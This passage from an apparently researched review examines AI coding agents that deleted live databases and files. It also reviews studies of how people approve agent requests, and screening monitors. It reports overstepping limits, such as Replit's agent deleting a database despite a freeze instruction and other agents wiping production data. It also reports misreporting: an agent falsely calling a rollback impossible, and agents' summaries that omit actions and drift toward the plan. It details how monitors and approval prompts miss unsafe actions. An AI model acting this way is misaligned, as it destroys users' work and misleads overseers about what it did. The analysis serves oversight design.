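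Railway initially indicated that it could not recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, then got involved. In 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane and Cooper both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two making contact. Cooper said the company keeps disaster backups in addition to its customers' own. Tom's Hardware reported that the data was apparently recovered in full. Reports differ on whether the recovery came one or two days after the deletion. PocketOS's outage lasted about 30 hours.

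Railway also broadened an existing policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, a form of soft deletion. Presumably the policy had not covered the agent's call. Crane wanted deletions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message.

### A rollback the agent said was impossible

In the best-known earlier case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, reported on social media that the agent had deleted his live database even though he had told it to make no more changes.

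Lemkin expected Replit's rollback feature to restore the data, but according to him, the agent told him it would not work in this case. He tried it anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

The agent's answer could have done more harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have spent days rebuilding data that he could restore in minutes. A later rollback could then have erased any new data entered into the rebuilt database.

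### Lecture notes, a hobby project and a television series

In autumn 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, Claude deleted a year's lecture notes on constitutional law and his current syllabus. He recovered the files through Dropbox, a service that keeps copies of a computer's files online. Such services also copy deletions, so recovery depends on their keeping deleted files for some time.

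Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, retells a developer's Reddit post about a similar loss in July. The developer had connected an agent running Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands by itself. The agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a scratch database, which it empties first, but the agent gave it the address of the live one, which reset all 22 tables.

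The agent stopped within minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. Backups and other sources preserved most of the information, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site. This account comes from one person's post, and nobody else appears to have confirmed it.

The television case turned out differently. In October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, a month before its premiere. The sources said that the production company had given the agent access to its server and that hundreds of days of work were lost (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown.

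TV4 then denied that AI was responsible. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4's investigation found that a person had deleted the edit by mistake and that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so the producers could cut the series again, but the premiere moved to 2027. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, but no other named party has given an account of the cause. The case should therefore not count as an agent accident, although its lesson about backups applies to agents too.

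### Backups within the agent's reach

PocketOS's own backups failed because anyone who could delete the volume could also delete them. Neither the agent nor Crane could reach the copies that saved the company. A copy is enough to protect against a disk failure, but a backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot access it.

Undo works only if the recovery data survives the mistake. In ordinary undo it usually does, because a writer who deletes a paragraph by mistake can't easily delete the undo history at the same time. But a coding agent that can run shell commands can often delete its own recovery data. Gemini CLI, for example, saves the project in a hidden store on the same computer. The programmer can use it to reverse a bad edit, but a command that wiped the whole home folder could delete the store too.

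Operators can fix this by storing backups under a separate account whose password the agent does not have, or by using a service that delays every deletion and does not let the caller skip the delay. Either measure also protects against an employee who makes the same mistake or an attacker who has stolen a password.

### Backups that nobody has tested

The television producers' backup did not work when they needed it. A copying program may have stopped months earlier or left out a folder, for example. The owner sees no warning until they try to restore the files, so people trust a broken backup as much as a working one.

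A backup's reliability can matter a lot when someone decides how freely an agent may act. Suppose one call in 1,000 of a certain kind destroys important data by mistake, and losing the data for good would cost $50,000. If the backup works 99% of the time, the expected permanent loss is 50 cents per call ($50,000 / 1,000 × 0.01). If it works only 70% of the time, the expected loss is $15 per call.

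Suppose a person could review each call for 5 dollars and catch 80% of the errors. The review would save an average of 40 cents per call with the good backup and 12 dollars with the unreliable one. An operator who wrongly believes the backup is good will reasonably skip the review and lose an average of 7 dollars per call. A single practice restore could reveal that the backup is unreliable, but one success cannot show that it works 99% of the time. Showing that requires regular tests.

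### Errors that come to light too late

People noticed the deletions at PocketOS and the hobby website quickly because an empty database is hard to miss. An agent that changes the prices of a few products or merges two customers' records does less visible damage, and weeks may pass before anyone complains. By then the retention period may have ended, or a restore would erase weeks of later work.

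Even a total loss can go unnoticed until it is too late to undo. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening and the staff return at nine on Monday morning, 63 hours have passed, and a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion has run out. A lecturer who teaches a course once a year might not open the notes for months. The retention period should therefore depend on how often someone looks at the data, not on how quickly people notice an error once they look.

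The software could also help people notice deletions sooner by telling them what the agent deleted, as Gmail does with its undo link. A daily list of deleted and overwritten files would give an owner who read it a chance to restore them before the retention period ended, though it would not prevent accidents.

### False reports about what can be recovered

The Replit agent said a rollback was impossible when it was possible. The PocketOS agent called its deletion "the most destructive, irreversible action possible," but Railway reversed it. Railway's early replies also indicated that the data was gone, so people can also mistake a reversible deletion for a permanent one.

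An agent's context may contain the call it made and the reply, but usually not the hosting company's backup arrangements or a database's retention settings. A language model asked whether data is recoverable will still answer fluently, and its wording won't show whether it checked. An apology makes this worse if readers take it as a sign of candour. The agent that deleted Baude's files blamed its "own carelessness," which gave him no information about where to find them.

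A false claim that data is recoverable is probably more dangerous than a false claim that it is lost. People told that their data is gone will often ask the provider anyway, as Crane did, but those told that a backup exists may put off checking until the retention period is over. Operators should treat either claim from an agent as a guess, stop further changes to the affected system, and ask whoever stores the data.

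Better software could base the answer on records. POLAR works out a recovery sequence from a formal description of how tools and data depend on each other, and presents it before the agent acts, so a person can see whether recovery is possible and refuse the action if necessary. Bhatia and Neuman propose that a system that has to stop mid-task should list what it has completed, what it has undone, what is pending and what it cannot reverse. The system would have to take these facts from its logs and the outside services' records, since a list written from the model's memory would have the same weakness as the Replit agent's answer.

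### Why the accidents give no accident rate

News reports do not show how often agents destroy data, because nobody has published the number of tasks that agents completed without harm over the same period. Newspapers are also unlikely to report small accidents that undo repaired at once. The television story shows that a loss may attract attention because someone blames AI, even when the evidence points to another cause.

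The reports are also weak evidence that being able to recover data makes people careless. Crane, Lemkin and Baude described what they lost and how they got it back, but none of them said they had given an agent more freedom because a backup existed. The developer of the hobby website let an agent run commands on a live database, but may have done so for convenience or because the site was unimportant. To test whether believing in recovery affects these decisions, researchers would have to ask operators about their backups before an accident and then compare the permissions they grant.

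## Do people check what an agent asks them to approve?

An approval prompt is supposed to stop an agent's harmful action before anyone needs a backup. It works only if people take the time to check requests and can tell harmful ones from harmless ones. Anthropic has published how often people approve requests from its agent, and researchers have begun to measure how often people approve requests they should refuse.

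### How often people approve and interrupt

By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

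Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but many interruptions aren't attempts to catch errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people gave missing information or a correction in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% people had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Those who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, so some of the difference may come from who they are rather than from experience.

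Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. People were involved in fewer of the calls for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), although more can presumably go wrong in a complex task.

Only 0.8% of the calls seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 calls in this sample. The much higher 21% in *Can You Undo It?* is a share of tools, not of calls. Both figures rely on AI classification, and Anthropic could not check the calls by hand for privacy reasons.

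Developers' own accounts suggest that many requests get little attention. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

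Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some actions without close review (61% versus 67%, not a significant difference). Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who didn't (43%). This gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more freely. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

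### Why 93% proves little

A high acceptance rate doesn't show that people are inattentive, because most of an agent's requests may be fine. Let b be the share of requests that are harmful, g the share of harmless requests that a person approves, and h the share of harmful requests that the person approves. The overall acceptance rate is

(1 − b) × g + b × h

A reviewer who catches every harmful request would look almost the same in Anthropic's data as one who catches none. If one request in 100 is harmful and both reviewers approve 94% of the harmless ones, the first approves 93.1% of all requests and the second approves 94.1%.

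To measure h, researchers have to know which requests are harmful. The simplest way is to plant some.

### Planted requests

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each person judged twelve requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

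Four groups of 20 people saw different prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

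The short description left out the restriction and the file's history, so even careful people would have missed some of the unsafe requests. More information helped, but people took about twice as long and refused slightly more harmless requests. The last two prompts contained the same facts, so the difference between them measures only the effect of organising the information. After adjustment, the organised prompt did 7.9 percentage points better, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of these prompts.

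The acceptance rate is a poor measure of whether people catch unsafe requests. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and people answered as they did in the experiment, they would accept 91% of all requests with the shortest prompt, including more than half of the unsafe ones. With the best prompt, they would stop about three more of every ten unsafe requests, but they would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones for every 1,000 requests overall. Real users would probably do worse at catching unsafe requests, because people who rarely see one have less reason to look for it.

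In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For a second group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including the seven that went beyond the request. The third group set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

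| Who decided | Prompts per person | Extra actions approved when shown | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 40.3% | 142 s |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 46.1% | 120 s |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 66.8% | 129 s |

Setting rules did not protect people, because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then mostly said yes when the agent asked. The 66.8% approval rate is somewhat misleading because it leaves out requests that the rules refused automatically, such as deletions for people who had chosen "never". Counting those refusals, 60% of the extra actions still went ahead in the group that set rules, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

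In the group asked to approve every action, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, an extra step the user might well have welcomed. It is harder to explain why 12 let it read private messages and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. The group with ten prompts approved slightly more extra actions than the group with 18, so fewer prompts didn't make people choosier. But two minutes of decisions is probably too short to show the benefit of fewer interruptions.

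Nothing real was at stake in either experiment, and the participants' only job was to answer the requests. These results are the best evidence so far that people approve many requests they should refuse, but we can't infer from them how often this happens at work.

### How an approval prompt differs from a confirmation dialog

Someone answering a classic confirmation dialog has just asked for the action and knows what they meant to do. A person supervising an agent did not choose the action, so they can't check it against their own intention. They have to work out what the agent is trying to do and whether that serves the task.

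Users may also not understand the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of those, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever instructions the script contains. The file name in a deletion dialog is easier to understand, at least for the person who created the file.

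Finally, agents ask far more often. In the dialog experiments, attention had fallen sharply after twenty similar prompts, and an agent can send hundreds in a session. Some users approve everything automatically to avoid them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports, but the reports include only cases that went wrong, so they don't measure how risky the setting is. People who supervise agents also may not be looking at the screen. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one of twelve regular AI users interviewed described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

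### One approval for the finished work

A person can let the agent work in an isolated copy and approve the result once, instead of approving each step. A programmer's agent might edit a copy of the project inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer and from the internet. The programmer then compares the copy with the original and accepts the changes or throws the copy away. Until the programmer accepts the changes, the agent can't damage anything outside the sandbox.

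Isolating an agent in a sandbox takes work. Anthropic says that each new capability needs configuring and that anything that needs access to the network or the main computer breaks the isolation. An agent that has to query a live database or answer customers can't do its whole job in a sandbox. If colleagues keep working while the agent does, someone also has to merge their changes with the agent's.

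The bigger problem is that the final change may be too large to check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found it hard to review large or multi-file changes, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write.

Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic tests, and sometimes passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some made only generic checks, others ran tests that could not have exposed the defect, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Someone who approves only the finished work may therefore catch little more than the automatic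 tests do.

Some harmful actions leave no trace in the finished work. If an agent without a sandbox sends a file of passwords to an outside server while fixing a bug, the corrected code can still be correct in every respect. The agent's summary is unlikely to mention the file either. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an analysis of recorded coding sessions, finds that agents' closing reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, regardless of how the session went. The further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report drifted back towards that plan. A person who approved the plan and then read the report could easily conclude that the agent had followed the plan.

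In the three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed errors even when they had a list and summary of the agents' steps. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong.

A single approval at the end can also waste time. If an agent goes wrong at step 5 of a 30-step task, a person who checks only at the end may have to discard 26 steps, compared with six if they check every ten steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that times confirmations to minimize how long people spend checking and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with these intermediate confirmations than with one at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The benefit depends on how often agents fail. Zhou and colleagues cite success rates of around 30% on long tasks, and agents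 have improved a great deal since, so fewer checks would probably be worthwhile now. The experiment did not measure how many harmful actions people prevented.

People can also intervene before the agent starts. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) configured agents in advance to prevent particular mistakes and revised plans with them. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends showing the intended plan, then asking for confirmation only when a step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the task. This is design advice rather than an experimental finding, but it would give people fewer prompts, each with a clear reason.

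### Drafts and delays

For messages, the equivalent of an isolated copy is a folder of drafts. The agent writes each email, but only the person can send it. The recipient and text of an email are much easier to judge than a command. However, every message has to wait for the person, and someone with fifty drafts to read each morning may start sending them unread, just as people approve other repeated prompts without reading them.

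Delayed sending avoids the wait for approval, because the message goes out unless someone cancels it in time. Yan suggests, but did not test, a similar design for reversible actions, in which the user can stop the action during a short countdown or undo it afterwards. The drawback is that the action goes ahead even if nobody is watching the countdown, whereas an unanswered approval prompt blocks it.

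In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), an experiment similar to this arrangement, people completed eight tasks themselves and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, on eight, all on pages designed to manipulate users. They supervised by watching a video of the agent. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of the results, supervising helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. These people had been told to watch, however. A ten-second countdown doesn't protect someone who has gone to lunch, so a delay for an unattended agent should last until the person is likely to be back.

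### Letting restorable actions run

Another option is for the agent to ask only about actions the person can't undo. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside the project without any check, because programmers can review and reverse those edits with version control. This removes prompts for one of the agent's most common actions. But version control can restore only what the programmer has committed to it, so an edit may still destroy uncommitted work.

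How many prompts this saves depends on the job. It would have saved none in the recorded customer service tasks discussed earlier.

Automatic approval can also cover too much. Programmers who are tired of prompts sometimes allow all commands of one kind, such as any Python program, which permits almost everything a computer can do. Anthropic therefore drops such rules when a user switches on auto mode. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since people may simply be tired. A narrower rule does less damage if the approvals were careless. Yan suggests, for example, that after repeated approvals of messages to one person, the software could offer a rule for that person only and keep asking about new recipients.

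### A second model that screens requests

In auto mode, a second language model checks the agent's commands, web access and other riskier calls before they run, in place of a person. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. A quick first check flags doubtful calls, and a slower second check reconsiders them.

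Anthropic tested this on three sets of calls, using its older model Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the screener:

| Calls tested | After the first check | After both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees' agents | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real calls that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

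The second check removed most false alarms but let more dangerous calls through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 calls, all from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so it leaves out dangerous calls that nobody noticed. We also can't conclude that the model beats people by comparing this rate with the 24% to 55% of unsafe requests that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved, since the requests were different and no one has tested both on the same set. Anthropic says the screener is better than having no prompts but arguably worse than someone who reviews every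 action carefully, and that it should not replace careful review on high-stakes systems.

Most alarms will be false if dangerous calls are rare. If ten in 10,000 calls were dangerous, the screener would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. A person who had to answer all 48 alarms would soon start approving them without checking. Auto mode avoids this by returning the refusal to the agent, which looks for a safer way. It asks the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, so most false alarms don't interrupt the user.

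Screening doesn't always need a language model. Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records where each file's contents came from and compares the effect of a request with the user's restriction. They tested it with two small language models as agents, running each 120 times with planted instructions meant to make it break a restriction. When the monitor blocked suspicious requests, the number of runs with harmful actions fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of 120 harmless tasks. But the monitor depends on complete records. When the researchers removed some of them and the monitor blocked every request it could not check, agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks.

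### Stating what cannot be reversed

The prompt could also tell people whether they can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer, but none of the agent experiments changed only this part of the prompt, so its effect is unknown.

The indirect evidence is mixed. A sentence about the consequence seemed to reduce unsafe approvals in the study by Hossain and colleagues, though the estimate was uncertain. In Yan's simulation, people approved permanently deleting an old timesheet about as often as buying travel insurance. They may have thought the timesheet was worthless, so the deletion being permanent gave them little reason to refuse. A useful prompt would therefore also say what would be lost, for instance "This deletes 4,212 customer records, and there is no backup."

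Such a sentence has to be true, because software that wrongly calls an action reversible encourages the misplaced reliance that Dix and colleagues warned about. The software can't rely on toolmakers' descriptions, which often disagreed with the classes in *Can You Undo It?*. If it marks every doubtful call as irreversible, people will see the warning constantly and stop reading it. If Anthropic's 0.8% is roughly right, an accurate warning would appear about once in 125 calls, which is rare enough to stand out.
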